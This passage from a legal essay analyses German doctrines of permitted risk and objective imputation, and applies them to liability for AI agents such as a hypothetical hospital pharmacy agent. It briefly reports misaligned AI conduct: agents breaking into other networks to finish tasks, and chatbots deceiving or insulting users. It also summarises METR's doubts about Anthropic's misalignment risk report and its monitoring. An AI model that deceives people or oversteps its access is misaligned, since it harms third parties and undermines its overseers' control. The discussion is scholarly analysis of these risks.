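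On the prevailing view, permitted risk limits the duty of care. The manager did all that the duty required and so was not negligent. On this view, the doctrine adds nothing to the ordinary test for negligence. Maiwald calls it a formalised description of the care people must take, and Diethelm Kienapfel calls it a conclusion that gives a court no method for reaching it. The court still has to work out, one by one, which precautions the manager had to take.

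Other scholars place the doctrine in objective imputation, a test under which a harm counts as someone's doing only if that person created a forbidden risk and that risk produced the harm. The manager created a permitted risk, so the death is not legally his doing. In negligence cases, the choice between this reasoning and the prevailing one makes little practical difference.

The doctrine can matter for intentional offences, because a risk may be permitted whatever the person who creates it is thinking. Mitsch takes the controversial view that a driver who keeps to the speed limit stays within the permitted risk even if he thinks a pedestrian is likely to step into the road. Urs Kindhäuser objects that the rules of care excuse only people who were unable to avoid the harm. In his view, someone who recognises that harm is probable and could avoid it, but carries on, always breaches their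 duty. Kindhäuser has the better argument, since a driver who expects a pedestrian to step out can slow down.

The imputation view also affects endangerment offences, which are crimes of creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. Because these offences require no harmful result, a court has no result to impute. Mitsch concludes that permitted risk, understood in this way, cannot be a defence to them.

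Older writers treated permitted risk as a justification, like self-defence, and some scholars in Slovakia still do. On this view the manager did what the law of homicide forbids, but an overriding public interest made it lawful. The difficulty is that people must tolerate justified acts. A burglar, for example, has no right of self-defence against a householder who lawfully fights him off. The neighbour would likewise have to tolerate the gas, and could not plead self-defence or necessity when she was charged with smashing the cabinet.

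She is better off under the other two views, because neither gives the manager a right to harm her. She can at least plead necessity, which allows people to damage property to avert a much greater danger. She may also be able to plead self-defence, but this is less clear because section 32 of the *Criminal Code* requires an unlawful attack, and many scholars do not regard careful conduct as one.

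The justification view also faces a logical objection. A person needs a justification for negligence only after breaching the duty of care, but somebody who has stayed within the permitted risk has not breached it. This objection and the neighbour's predicament seem reason enough to prefer the prevailing view. American lawyers do without a separate doctrine because the Model Penal Code already limits negligence to *unjustifiable* risks. Maiwald doubts that German lawyers need one either, because existing rules already allow people to take many risks.

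### The limits of the permission

Under the doctrine of permitted risk, the state allows a dangerous business to operate under certain conditions, but this permission does not cover every offence someone commits in the course of that business. If a leak causes an accident, and the manager skipped a required inspection that would have revealed the leak, he cannot plead that some accidents are unavoidable, because the inspection could have prevented this one.

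The permission also depends on what people know at the time. A driver may overtake a motorcyclist, even though any motorcyclist might swerve, but must hold back if this one is visibly about to do so. Similarly, if the manager learns that valves like his have burst at another plant, he can no longer rely on them, even if he installed and maintained them correctly. Sachoulidou's general principle is that society should reconsider its tolerance of a risk once it becomes clear that trust in the precautions is not, or is no longer, justified. The new knowledge doesn't make the manager guilty of anything that happened before he had reason to doubt the valves.

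The state can also withdraw permission for a whole technology. In *Kalkar*, which concerned a reactor that never went into operation, the German Constitutional Court held that new developments may oblige parliament to re-examine an earlier decision. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to phase out nuclear power. Eight plants stopped production that August, and the law set a closing date for each of the others, the last at the end of 2022. An ethics commission had advised the government that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed, but that people now saw a large accident as a real possibility. Kersten finds it paradoxical that the country considered the technology too dangerous to keep but acceptable for another ten years.

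Permitted risk protects people from punishment, but it does not exempt them from strict liability under civil law. In 1838, Prussia made railway companies pay for accidents regardless of fault, more than thirty years before von Bar explained why nobody should be punished for them. In Germany today, the keeper of a car normally owes compensation to a pedestrian injured by the car, even if the driver made no mistake.

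Sachoulidou warns that under the doctrine victims will have to tolerate certain harms without redress. That is true wherever no strict liability rule applies. German law has none for cyclists, for example, so a pedestrian hurt by a careful cyclist usually gets no compensation.

### Is it fair to the victims?

Society knows that some useful activities will kill people, and permits them because it does not know who will die. Gunnar Duttge, whom Kızılırmak cites, sees a problem when some people benefit from an activity and others suffer the harm. He also opposes weighing the interests as courts do in cases of necessity, because this would bring utilitarian calculation into the law where lives are at stake.

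German law normally rejects such calculations. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. If the state may not sacrifice the passengers to save more people, it is not obvious why it may license an industry that will certainly kill somebody.

One answer is that nobody has chosen the victims of an industry, whereas the passengers in the airliner are particular people whom the air force would kill on purpose. A railway licence exposes everyone to a small risk, and in return nearly everyone can travel. This argument is good for road traffic but weaker for Kalkar, where the farmer lived much closer to the reactor than people in distant cities but would have gained no more from it. Susanne Beck therefore argues that the permitted risk should be minimal when an activity endangers people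 who have nothing to do with it, but can be greater for those who knowingly accept the danger.

In *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, a paper on criminal law and innovation, Fateh-Moghadam (2019) argues that if punishment serves to restore confidence in a broken rule, there is no reason to punish a manager who did everything the law required. The victim's loss is a separate matter, and strict civil liability can shift it from people harmed by chance to those who profit from the activity.

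Compensation is a poor substitute for a life, and Günter Stratenwerth remarks that nobody would call it permissible to kill a pedestrian merely because the accident was unavoidable. Both points are reasons to permit fewer dangerous activities or require more precautions, but they are not good reasons to punish the manager, because imprisoning him would not make the activity safer or spread its burdens more fairly. People who find the doctrine unfair should object to legislators' decisions about which activities to permit and who pays for the accidents.

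## When the risk of releasing an AI agent counts as permitted

German law already sets conditions for self-driving cars. Since 2017 it has allowed a car to drive itself if somebody on board stays alert enough to take over, and since 2021 the authorities have been able to approve vehicles that carry only passengers. Max Tauschhuber, a researcher on robot law, explains in the Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?* that under the 2017 rules the system must, among other things, obey traffic rules and let the driver override it. No German statute sets comparable conditions for an agent that runs a company's computers or orders a hospital's drugs. If such an agent kills somebody, a criminal court will have to decide for itself whether the developer was allowed to take the risk.

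### What a court would ask

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an agent that keeps their pharmacies stocked. A drug runs out, the agent switches to a substitute, and a patient who is allergic to it dies. A prosecutor charges the manager who approved the agent's release with negligent homicide.

The court would need to know what good the agent does. Gless and colleagues want stricter standards of care for robots of little social value, such as toys, than for self-driving cars. The case for permitting the pharmacy agent's risk is stronger if the agent prevents dangerous shortages than if it merely saves the hospital two salaries, since greater efficiency is a poor reason to accept more deaths.

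It also matters who is in danger. The patient did not choose the agent but was one of the people it was supposed to help. A firm hacked by someone else's agent gains nothing from that agent, and on Susanne Beck's view it should have to tolerate very little risk from it. The number of people exposed matters too. Google's chatbot Gemini once told a student "please die", whereas xAI's Grok insulted thousands of users in July 2025. A flaw in an agent may recur in every hospital that bought it, unlike a single pharmacist's misreading of a label.

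The German lawyer Schömig proposed a scale in 2023 that combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. An activity that could do severe harm, but probably won't, is a high risk and calls for extra care. If nobody knows the probability, the activity moves into the scale's top class, and people must refrain from it unless they can lower the risk. A developer who can't say how often its agent picks a dangerous drug is therefore worse off than one who knows that this is rare. The rule that doubts favour the accused would not help the first developer, because a prosecutor can prove that the developer did not know. The failure rates of new products are always uncertain at first, but the developer could have run a trial in one hospital with a pharmacist checking every order.

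The court would then consider whether the developer could have chosen a safer design. *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), a University of Würzburg briefing on criminal liability for software errors, defines the required level of safety as the one a careful manufacturer would have chosen after weighing the risk to users against the cost of reducing it. The more important the interests in danger, the more the manufacturer must spend. Here the developer could have given the agent access to allergy records or required a pharmacist to confirm each substitution. Confirmation takes a minute and would probably have saved the patient, so the manager could not call this death a residual risk.

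The answer is less obvious for an agent that takes thousands of small steps an hour. If a person had to approve each step, the agent would be of little use. But the developer can still require approval for the few steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting records that have no backup.

### Harm that society takes upon itself

Suppose the developer had taken all these precautions and a patient died anyway because the agent failed in a way that no test had revealed. Gless and colleagues propose attributing such harm to society, which accepts certain residual risks in return for the benefits of intelligent machines. Nobody would be considered negligent, provided that the developer had used the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor the agent, and had reacted at once to reports of harm.

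The proposal builds on the rule about the ordinary risks of life that protects the nephew whose uncle dies in a plane crash. In 2016 the three scholars thought robots were still too unusual to count as ordinary risks, so courts would normally attribute the harm they caused to the people behind them. They expected this to change once self-driving cars were common. But they were willing to relax the duty of care before then, because robots would soon disappear from the market if even the greatest care could not protect their makers from punishment.

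Sachoulidou doubts that anyone can yet say how much risk to permit. The doctrine depends on knowing how much danger society should tolerate, and in 2024 neither the use of AI systems nor their risks had become normal. She cites the long negotiations over the EU's AI Act as evidence that innovation and safety are hard to balance, and thinks legislators are struggling to keep up.

Chatbots have become ordinary since then, but agents that work unattended for hours with access to other people's systems are newer. Still, permission cannot depend on familiarity, because if the law permitted only familiar risks, no new technology could become familiar. Familiarity is also weak evidence of consent. Most people put up with the loss of privacy that comes with smartphones, for example, without having weighed it against the benefits.

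Her objection is stronger against the claim that *society* has agreed to the risk. Nobody asked the patient, and the German parliament has not voted on agents as it did on nuclear power and self-driving cars. But a court can acquit the manager just by finding that he or she did everything the law could reasonably expect, whether or not society has agreed to the risk. That is what permitted risk means on the prevailing view.

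### The Aschaffenburg accident

German lawyers often discuss these questions using a 2012 accident near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria. As the Goethe-Institut recounts it, a man had a stroke while driving into Alzenau. He lost consciousness but kept hold of the steering wheel and jerked the car to the right, toward some bushes, where it would probably have stopped without hurting anyone. The lane-keeping assistant steered the car back onto the road, and it continued into the town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child.

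The driver was not at fault, because he could not have foreseen the stroke. The carmaker's case is harder, because engineers can foresee that a driver will occasionally lose consciousness, and the assistant did exactly what they built it to do. Eric Hilgendorf, who directs the research centre where Tauschhuber works, uses the accident to argue for applying permitted risk to autonomous systems, provided the manufacturer has done everything possible and reasonable to reduce the danger.

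In 2012 the carmaker could probably have met that condition. Lane-keeping assistants prevent accidents when drivers doze off or look away, and the University of Würzburg briefing argues that a technology which reduces an accepted danger need not be safe in every situation from the start. But engineers learned from the accident what to improve. In 2014 Volkswagen introduced a system that stops the car if the driver stops reacting, and since July 2024 EU law has required a drowsiness warning in every new car. A company that sold the 2012 assistant unchanged today could hardly call the same accident unavoidable.

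The standard of care may rise much faster for agents than for cars. Developers release new models every few months, often with new safeguards, so every careful developer may now take a precaution that was experimental six months ago.

### Does the agent replace a larger risk?

A developer's best argument may be that the agent does a job more safely than the people who were already doing it. Andreas Hoyer distinguishes innovations that only lower an existing risk from those that offer new benefits but also bring new or greater risks. Few dispute that the first kind should be permitted. He would permit the second kind only if the added benefits clearly outweigh the added risks.

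Hardly any innovation is purely beneficial. A seat belt, for example, can trap someone in a burning car. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice nevertheless found that the advantages of wearing one were overwhelmingly clear. It could reach that conclusion because there were years of accident data.

Such data now exist for driverless cars too. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues compared the taxis' crashes up to January 2025 with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places and on the same types of road (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. At junctions, they had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which someone was injured.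 None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers. The company's figures up to September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer serious crashes.

The company collected the mileage figures and employs the researchers, but only a very large error could account for differences this large. The data are weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have one or two deaths over 127 million miles, and even a record with no deaths could easily be luck.

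The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Police records include drunk and exhausted drivers, and nearly any self-driving vehicle should be safer than they are. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. A developer whose vehicle is only safer than the average driver has not met that standard, though a 90% reduction probably exceeds it comfortably.

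One company's success does not justify another's product either. By April 2024 the American road safety regulator had linked Tesla's Autopilot, which a driver has to supervise, to 13 fatal crashes. A car that is safer on average may still make mistakes that no human would, or shift the risk to different people, for example by protecting its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Because thousands of cars may share the same software, one faulty update could cause many accidents on the same day. A court would have to weigh these dangers against the lives saved.

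If the replacement argument succeeds, it may eventually be used against people who refuse the new technology. In 1989 the Federal Court of Justice held that not using a modern medical device could be negligent. Another German court found a driver grossly negligent in civil law for switching off his car's stability control and forgetting to switch it back on. Some writers therefore expect that driving a car oneself will one day breach the duty of care. This seems premature while most people cannot buy a driverless car.

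Most agents have no record comparable to Waymo's. Car crashes are easy to count, American regulators require companies to report those involving automated vehicles, and distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. For agents, it is not clear what to count. METR's catalogue of incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble. Gray Swan's tests produce rates, but there are none for human employees given the same tasks.

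Where an agent can be compared with a human, the comparison may count against the agent. A human administrator told to free disk space may delete the wrong file, but will almost never break into another company's network to do it. For that kind of harm, the agent adds a risk rather than replacing an existing one. The argument works better in fields where people's error rates are already known. Researchers can, for instance, test whether an AI system finds tumours that radiologists miss by giving both the same scans. Even if it does, the safest option may be to use the system together with a radiologist, in which case a hospital that relied on the system alone would not be taking the required care.

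### Accepted practice and the state of science

Without a reliable baseline, the court has to judge the precautions themselves, and it needs a standard for that. The standards that the *Kalkar* judges compared include generally recognised technical rules and current scientific knowledge. The first would let a developer of agents test no more than its competitors do. The second would require it to find out what researchers know about agents' failures, including those the industry ignores.

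German product law leans toward the stricter standard. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice heard a claim by a driver whose side airbags had gone off when he drove through potholes. It held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, as far as is reasonable. Following industry custom is no excuse, since a whole industry may lag behind. But a manufacturer need not adopt a safer design until it is ready for mass production. A developer of agents would therefore not have to adopt a monitoring method that has only just appeared in a research paper, but could not easily justify leaving out a safeguard that a rival already sells.

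*Kalkar* also requires the authorities to refuse a licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it. Under the "best available" standard proposed by Gless and colleagues, by contrast, a developer who uses the best existing methods has done enough, even if those methods are poor. That is acceptable for an agent that might occasionally injure someone, provided its benefits are large, but much less acceptable for one that could cause a catastrophe.

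### What compliance with the rules proves

Developers would prefer a list of duties to an argument about the state of science. Fateh-Moghadam accepts that statutes and industry standards could help courts define due care, but in 2019 he found few binding ones for AI development. He names typical breaches that a court could recognise without them, such as mistakes in designing the model, choosing its training data and evaluating the safety of its results. Developers can usually detect these mistakes before release.

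The AI Act has since filled part of the gap. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and safety components of power grids, to reduce hazards until the residual risk is "acceptable", but it does not specify how low that is. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

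The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Until there are official European standards, they can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes its own safety framework, defines in advance which risks it will accept, and checks each model against those criteria before release.

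Sachoulidou expects developers to cite compliance with such rules as evidence that they acted lawfully and were not negligent. This is reasonable, but compliance is not conclusive evidence. Rules cover typical dangers, and the code concentrates on large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The developer of the pharmacy agent's underlying model could comply fully with the code without anyone checking whether the agent reads allergy records. A developer who knows of a danger that the rules do not cover must still deal with it.

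How much weight compliance deserves also depends on who wrote the rules. Bodies such as ISO and its German counterpart DIN are private institutions, and their standards are not laws, as the Goethe-Institut interview points out. In a 1998 case about soundproofing, the Federal Court of Justice held that DIN standards are only recommendations and may fall short of accepted practice. Private standards bodies are also drafting the European standards for the AI Act, with experts from industry taking part. Sachoulidou worries that these bodies will try to keep the industry's costs down instead of giving the people at risk the greatest protection. The code of practice is somewhat better in this respect because independent experts drafted it, though they consulted the companies.

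A company's own safety framework deserves the least weight as a defence, since the company chose the precautions and can change them. The framework may be more useful to the prosecution, because a developer that skips a test its own framework prescribes can hardly claim that the test was unnecessary or impossible. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, so a developer that violates its own framework there may also break the law.

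### Showing that the precautions suffice

Experts may disagree about whether a defendant met an agreed standard. In 1998 a wheel broke on a high-speed train at Eschede, in northern Germany, and 101 people died. Prosecutors charged three engineers with negligent homicide. Although engineers can load a steel wheel on a test rig until it cracks, the expert witnesses could not agree on whether the defendants had tested the wheel sufficiently. In 2003 the court ended the trial without a verdict after each engineer agreed to pay €10,000.

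It is harder to establish that an AI model is safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, maintained that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR examined this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led it to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

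If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, the case for permitting its release does not carry over to a more capable successor. The developer has to make the case again for each model and rely more on precautions each time.

METR's doubts would not be enough to convict anyone. A prosecutor would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and publishing an unconvincing risk report is not a crime. If nobody knows a better method, Anthropic may have met the "best available" standard. But an authority applying *Kalkar* would have to ask whether science can practically rule out a catastrophe, and according to METR, the company's report does not show that it can. A regulator could therefore find a release too uncertain to license even if the company's managers had committed no crime.

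## Objective imputation: tying the harm to the developer's risk

A prosecutor who charges negligent homicide has to prove that the developer took a forbidden risk and that the death resulted from that risk. Most German criminal law scholars connect the two through the theory of objective imputation (Goeckenjan, *Revision der Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung*, 2017). Judges seldom rely on the theory, but Kızılırmak notes that they usually reach the same results by other reasoning.

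Scholars needed such a theory because the usual test of causation covers too many people. Under that test, conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. A murderer's parents meet this test, and so do the hundreds of people who work on an AI model, including whoever labelled its training data. All these causes count equally, and a later one does not cancel an earlier one. In 1930 Richard Honig proposed that people should answer only for results they could have aimed at. Claus Roxin developed this idea into the modern test for objective imputation.

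### Roxin's test

Take the pharmacy agent again, whose substitute drug killed an allergic patient. This time the developer had skipped a test of how the agent handles allergies, which a careful developer would have run. A court that followed Roxin would take four steps:

1. **Factual causation.** Without the release, the agent would not have ordered the substitute, and the patient would have lived.
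2. **Creation of a forbidden risk.** By releasing the agent untested, the developer exposed patients to more danger than the law permits.
3. **Realisation of that risk.** The patient died because the agent overlooked an allergy. If the substitute had come from a contaminated batch, a different danger would have killed the patient, and the case would fail here.
4. **Purpose of the broken rule.** Careful developers run the test to protect patients from unsuitable drugs, and this patient died of one.

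Merely exposing another person to the normal risks of life does not create a forbidden risk, so the nephew who hopes for a plane crash goes free. Gless and colleagues apply the same rule to a man who persuades someone to walk in a forest, where a tree falls and kills her. In the Freiburg lecture course *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, Hefendehl puts fatal accidents involving careful drivers in the same category.

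If agents become a normal risk of life, that will help a doctor who recommends a hospital with a pharmacy agent more than it will help the agent's developer. Air crashes are a normal risk for passengers, but a mechanic who skips an inspection cannot use that as a defense. Gless and colleagues seem to agree, since they would still hold the makers of self-driving cars responsible for preventable errors once such cars are common.

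A person who reduces the danger to the victim doesn't create a forbidden risk either. In the textbook example, a man sees a stone flying at someone's head and deflects it onto her shoulder. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than human pharmacists doesn't necessarily fit this rule, because a pharmacist might not have harmed the patient whom the agent kills, and for that patient the agent is a new danger. The lives it saves elsewhere are a reason to permit its release, and a court should consider them when it decides whether the release was a permitted risk.

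In *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law*, Ingeborg Puppe illustrates the step from risk to harm with a man who drives to work knowing that his left indicator is broken. While he is waiting at a junction, an inattentive driver runs into the back of his car, and that driver's passenger is hurt. The man broke a rule and helped to cause the injury, but nobody would blame him for the injury. According to Puppe, this is because one has to mention his car to explain the crash, but not his broken indicator.

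The purpose of a rule matters when following it would have prevented the harm only by accident. The leading case, according to a teaching sheet from the University of Tübingen (2024), is the Reichsgericht's bicycle lamp decision. Two men were cycling in the dark without lights, one behind the other, when the man in front collided with an oncoming cyclist. A lamp on the second bicycle would have lit up the first and prevented the collision. The court did not hold the second man responsible, because the rule requiring lamps is meant to make a cyclist's own bicycle safe, not to light up other people's.

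Similarly, suppose the pharmacy agent's developer skipped a required test of whether the agent would help with biological weapons. The test would have delayed the release by a month, and the patient would have left hospital by then, but the patient's death still has nothing to do with the test's purpose. Puppe warns, however, that lawyers who talk about what a rule "intends" are treating it like a person unless they have a method for finding its purpose. Rules for AI are so new that their purposes will often be open to dispute.

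### Jakobs and the waiter

Günther Jakobs, one of the theorists who explain guilt by its social function, bases imputation on social roles. People answer for a harm only if they failed to do what others may expect of someone in their role. His best-known example is a biology student working as a waiter who recognizes from his studies that a fruit in the salad is poisonous but serves it anyway. Nobody expects a waiter to know botany, so Jakobs would not convict him of homicide, though the student might be guilty of failing to help someone in danger. Roxin would convict him of homicide because he knowingly served the poison.

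Most lawyers side with Roxin here, and it is hard to see why a job title should protect someone who knowingly serves poison. Roles are more useful for determining who had which duties in a large company. If an engineer who works on an agent's billing system has no reason to look at its safety tests, she should not answer for a failed test that she never saw. The manager who approves releases should answer for it, because reading test reports is part of that job.

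### Would the test have saved the patient?

Roxin's test becomes controversial when the harm might have happened even if the defendant had been careful. The standard example is a 1957 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. A lorry driver overtook a cyclist with a gap of about 75 centimetres, although he should have left at least a metre. The cyclist fell under the rear wheels and died. He turned out to have been very drunk, and he would probably have swerved into the lorry even if the driver had left enough room.

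The court did not hold the driver responsible for the death. On the prevailing view, a court may attribute a harm to a careless act only if careful conduct would almost certainly have prevented it. According to a sheet from the University of Tübingen (2025), the defendant is acquitted if he can plausibly show that the harm might have happened anyway, because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt.

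In 1962 Roxin proposed a different rule, the *risk-increase theory*. He too would acquit if careful conduct would certainly have made no difference. But if it might have saved the victim, he would attribute the death to a defendant who clearly raised the risk above the permitted level. The lorry driver would be guilty if a wider gap would have improved the cyclist's chances of survival.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that over a year the pharmacy agent has a 4% chance of killing a patient in any given hospital if the developer skips the allergy test, and a 1% chance if the developer runs the test and repairs what it reveals. Among 100 hospitals that use the untested agent, there will be about four deaths. With the tested agent there would have been about one. If the test prevents deaths and causes none, the share of deaths that it would have prevented is

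(4% − 1%) ÷ 4% = 75%.

The other quarter of the deaths would have happened even if the developer had run the test. Nobody can tell whether a particular patient was among them, so a court that requires near certainty must acquit. Roxin would attribute the death to the developer, because skipping the test made it four times as likely. An English civil court, which applies a lower standard of proof, might well award damages on the same evidence.

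Under the prevailing rule, even a developer who made an agent ten times as dangerous could cite a one-in-ten chance that the patient would have died anyway. The result looks even stranger when several people have died. If the four deaths are independent, the chance that the test would have saved none of the patients is one in 256. A court could be more than 99% sure that the developer's omission had killed at least one patient and still have to acquit the developer of each death.

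Kızılırmak finds the risk-increase theory reasonable for AI, where it is often impossible to reconstruct why something went wrong. If developers benefited from every doubt about the cause, the law would reward those who took the greatest risks. The Tübingen sheet of 2025 lists further support for the theory, including the textbook by Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Thomas Weigend, who is also one of the three scholars who wrote about robots.

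Opponents object that the theory punishes people for raising a risk, which turns a crime of causing death into an endangerment offence, and that it ignores the rule about doubt. Roxin's supporters reply that the court needs to be certain only that the risk went up, and in the example it is. But section 222 punishes people for causing death, and one in four convictions would be for a death that the test would not have prevented. It is also unclear how large an increase in risk has to be. A test that lowers the danger from 4% to 3.9% would have saved only one victim in forty, and it would be odd to convict the developer of all forty deaths. Kızılırmak's argument therefore seems a better reason for changing the statute than for reading it in Roxin's way.

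### Which careful conduct should the court imagine?

Puppe rejects any attempt to imagine what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, mainly because there are many ways of being careful. In one case, a drunk driver keeping to the 100 km/h speed limit killed a motorcyclist. He argued that he could not have avoided the collision even sober. The Federal Court of Justice convicted him because someone in his condition should have driven more slowly, and at a lower speed he could have avoided the collision. Puppe asks why the judges compared him with a slower drunk driver and not with a sober one.

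A prosecutor could do the same to a developer by comparing the untested agent with no agent at all. The patient would have lived without the agent, but might have died even if the agent had been tested. The fair comparison is with a tested agent, because if the court imagines that the developer had released nothing, the developer is liable for every harm the agent ever does, including harm that no test could have revealed. Puppe makes the same point about the drunk driver. If the court imagines that he had stayed at home, he is to blame even when somebody runs into the back of his stationary car.

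Puppe also objects that two careless people can each escape responsibility because of the other's carelessness. A driver passed too close to a stationary bus and killed a child who ran out from behind it. The court acquitted him because he might have hit the child even if he had kept a safe distance. But one could equally argue on the child's behalf that this driver would have hit even a careful child.

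The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the developer never built the pharmacy agent to read allergy records, and the hospital had left this patient's record blank. If only the developer had done its job, the agent would have read a blank record, and if only the hospital had, the agent would not have read the entry. Puppe would compare what happened with what would have happened if both had been careful. The patient would then have lived, so both are responsible.

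This convincingly answers the problem of mutual excuses, but it does not resolve the example of the 4% and the 1%, in which only the developer was careless. Puppe's method requires explaining the harm by causal laws, and no known law determines which drug a language model will choose.

### Does the agent's own choice break the chain?

Lawyers often stop attributing a harm to a careless person when somebody else freely takes control of events. In an example from Gless and colleagues, a careless driver injures a pedestrian, who dies when an arsonist sets fire to the hospital where she is recovering. She would not have been there without the accident, but courts attribute her death to the arsonist, not the driver.

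A developer might argue that an agent also takes over the course of events, as when a self-driving car suddenly swerves onto the pavement, seemingly by its own decision. Gless and colleagues give two reasons for still holding the people behind the car responsible. The apparent decision may be the result of careless programming. And since nobody can punish the car, there would be a responsibility gap if its makers went free as well.

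The point about appearances is a good reason to investigate, but it does not support liability if investigators find no programming error. The point about the gap is weaker. As Kızılırmak observes in another context, people are criminally liable because they meet the conditions of an offence, not because somebody else is exempt.

Roxin's test gives a better reason. The fire was a different danger from the one the driver had created, but a bad choice by the agent is exactly the danger its developer had to guard against, just as the zoo manager had to guard against an attack by an escaped tiger. Kızılırmak also rejects the comparison with a human intervener, arguing that today's AI systems cannot act in the criminal-law sense. But the argument from Roxin's test would hold even if they could, because a person who makes harm possible can be liable for it even when another human's free choice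 intervenes.

### The user who misuses the agent

A user who directs an agent to hurt someone commits an intentional crime, with the agent as the tool. Kızılırmak compares this to ordering a dog to attack. The user need not understand how the agent works, just as a poisoner need not understand how the poison works. In 1998 the Supreme Court of California remarked in passing that a burglar could use a robot to enter a building.

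It is harder to say whether the developer is guilty of negligence as well. Under an older doctrine, the *prohibition of regress*, a deliberate crime always shields people who carelessly made it possible. Gless and colleagues note that this protection is no longer absolute, and give the example of someone who leaves a loaded gun in a public place. In a similar German case from 2009, a 17-year-old killed 15 people in and around Winnenden with a pistol that his father had failed to lock away. A Stuttgart court convicted the father of negligent homicide, and in 2013, after an appeal, he received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

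Gun owners have to lock up their weapons because other people may misuse them. Developers build some safeguards for the same reason, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with an attack. If a developer carelessly leaves out such a safeguard and a user exploits the gap to kill someone, the death results from the danger the safeguard was meant to prevent. But the death is attributable only to the user if the developer took reasonable precautions and the user found an ingenious way around them. Software for everyday work may need fewer precautions than a pistol, because most people have no violent use for it.

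Outsiders can misuse an agent too. Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control* (2024), discusses attackers who put stickers on road signs to make self-driving cars ignore speed limits. In Bo's view, a programmer's responsibility for the resulting crash depends on whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the programmer should have protected the car against it.

Most users who misuse an agent are merely careless. Kızılırmak reports the view that people must expect ordinary carelessness from others, but gross carelessness can shift responsibility away from the person originally at fault. If an attacker injures someone and a doctor's ordinary mistake then kills the victim, the attacker remains responsible for the death, but if the mistake was gross, the death is mainly the doctor's doing. By analogy, the developer of the pharmacy agent must expect nurses to mistype a name now and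 then, but it need not expect a hospital to turn off every warning and ignore the complaints for months.

Customers may also retrain or adapt a model after its release. Kızılırmak rightly thinks the original developer would find it nearly impossible to supervise every such change, but the developer can still foresee some common changes and test for them.

Users may also be negligent, though Krook doubts this will often be easy to prove. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program and write a message, but not the hundreds of other decisions an agent may make after a single instruction. Krook expects users' liability to grow as the dangers become better known.

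When both the user and the developer are at fault, a criminal court attributes the whole death to each of them or to only one, and takes their degrees of fault into account at sentencing. Civil law can be more flexible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination in important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Under that law, courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

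### Typical and atypical risks

If an escaped tiger bites a passer-by, the harm is typical of tigers, but if it infects her with a disease, the harm is atypical. Kızılırmak applies this distinction to self-driving cars. A crash after a faulty lane change is a typical risk of such a car, but it would be atypical for the car's software to hack into a computer system.

A developer may avoid conviction if the harm was atypical. For example, a carmaker whose steering software broke into a bank would probably not be convicted, because the harm was unforeseeable.

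But an atypical harm may also fall outside the permitted risk. Kızılırmak argues that taking the required care does not make every such harm permitted, because that would give developers a carte blanche. Kızılırmak compares this to sport, where a footballer who injures an opponent in a fair tackle has stayed within the risks of the game, but a boxer who hides metal in his glove has not. Even in sport the line is hard to draw, and Kızılırmak doubts that existing theories can determine whether a brain haemorrhage from a tennis ball is a typical risk of tennis.

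Under these two positions, some harms seem to be neither permitted nor punishable. The positions are consistent because if nobody could have foreseen a harm, the developer was not negligent and needs no permission. The limit on permission matters for harms that a developer could foresee but that society did not accept. Kızılırmak imagines a self-driving bus that fails to recognise a child getting off and traps the child's hand in the door. Society may accept such buses because they crash less often, but that does not mean it accepts trapped hands. The manufacturer has to show what it did about the doors, not just point to the crash statistics.

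Consent rarely justifies the risk. A chatbot's users can agree to put up with an occasional insult, but agents often harm people who never used them and had no chance to agree to anything.

Whether a harm is typical also depends on what the system can do and what people know about it. A general-purpose agent that has internet access and can run commands has ordinary ways of attacking a bank, which steering software lacks. After the summer of 2026, the agent's developer can hardly call a break-in atypical. In 2025 Kızılırmak was unsure how to classify chatbots that insult users, leak their data or deceive them, because there was too little experience to judge by. Until there is more experience, Kızılırmak would keep the permission narrow, especially where lives are at stake.

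### Proof when nobody can explain the agent

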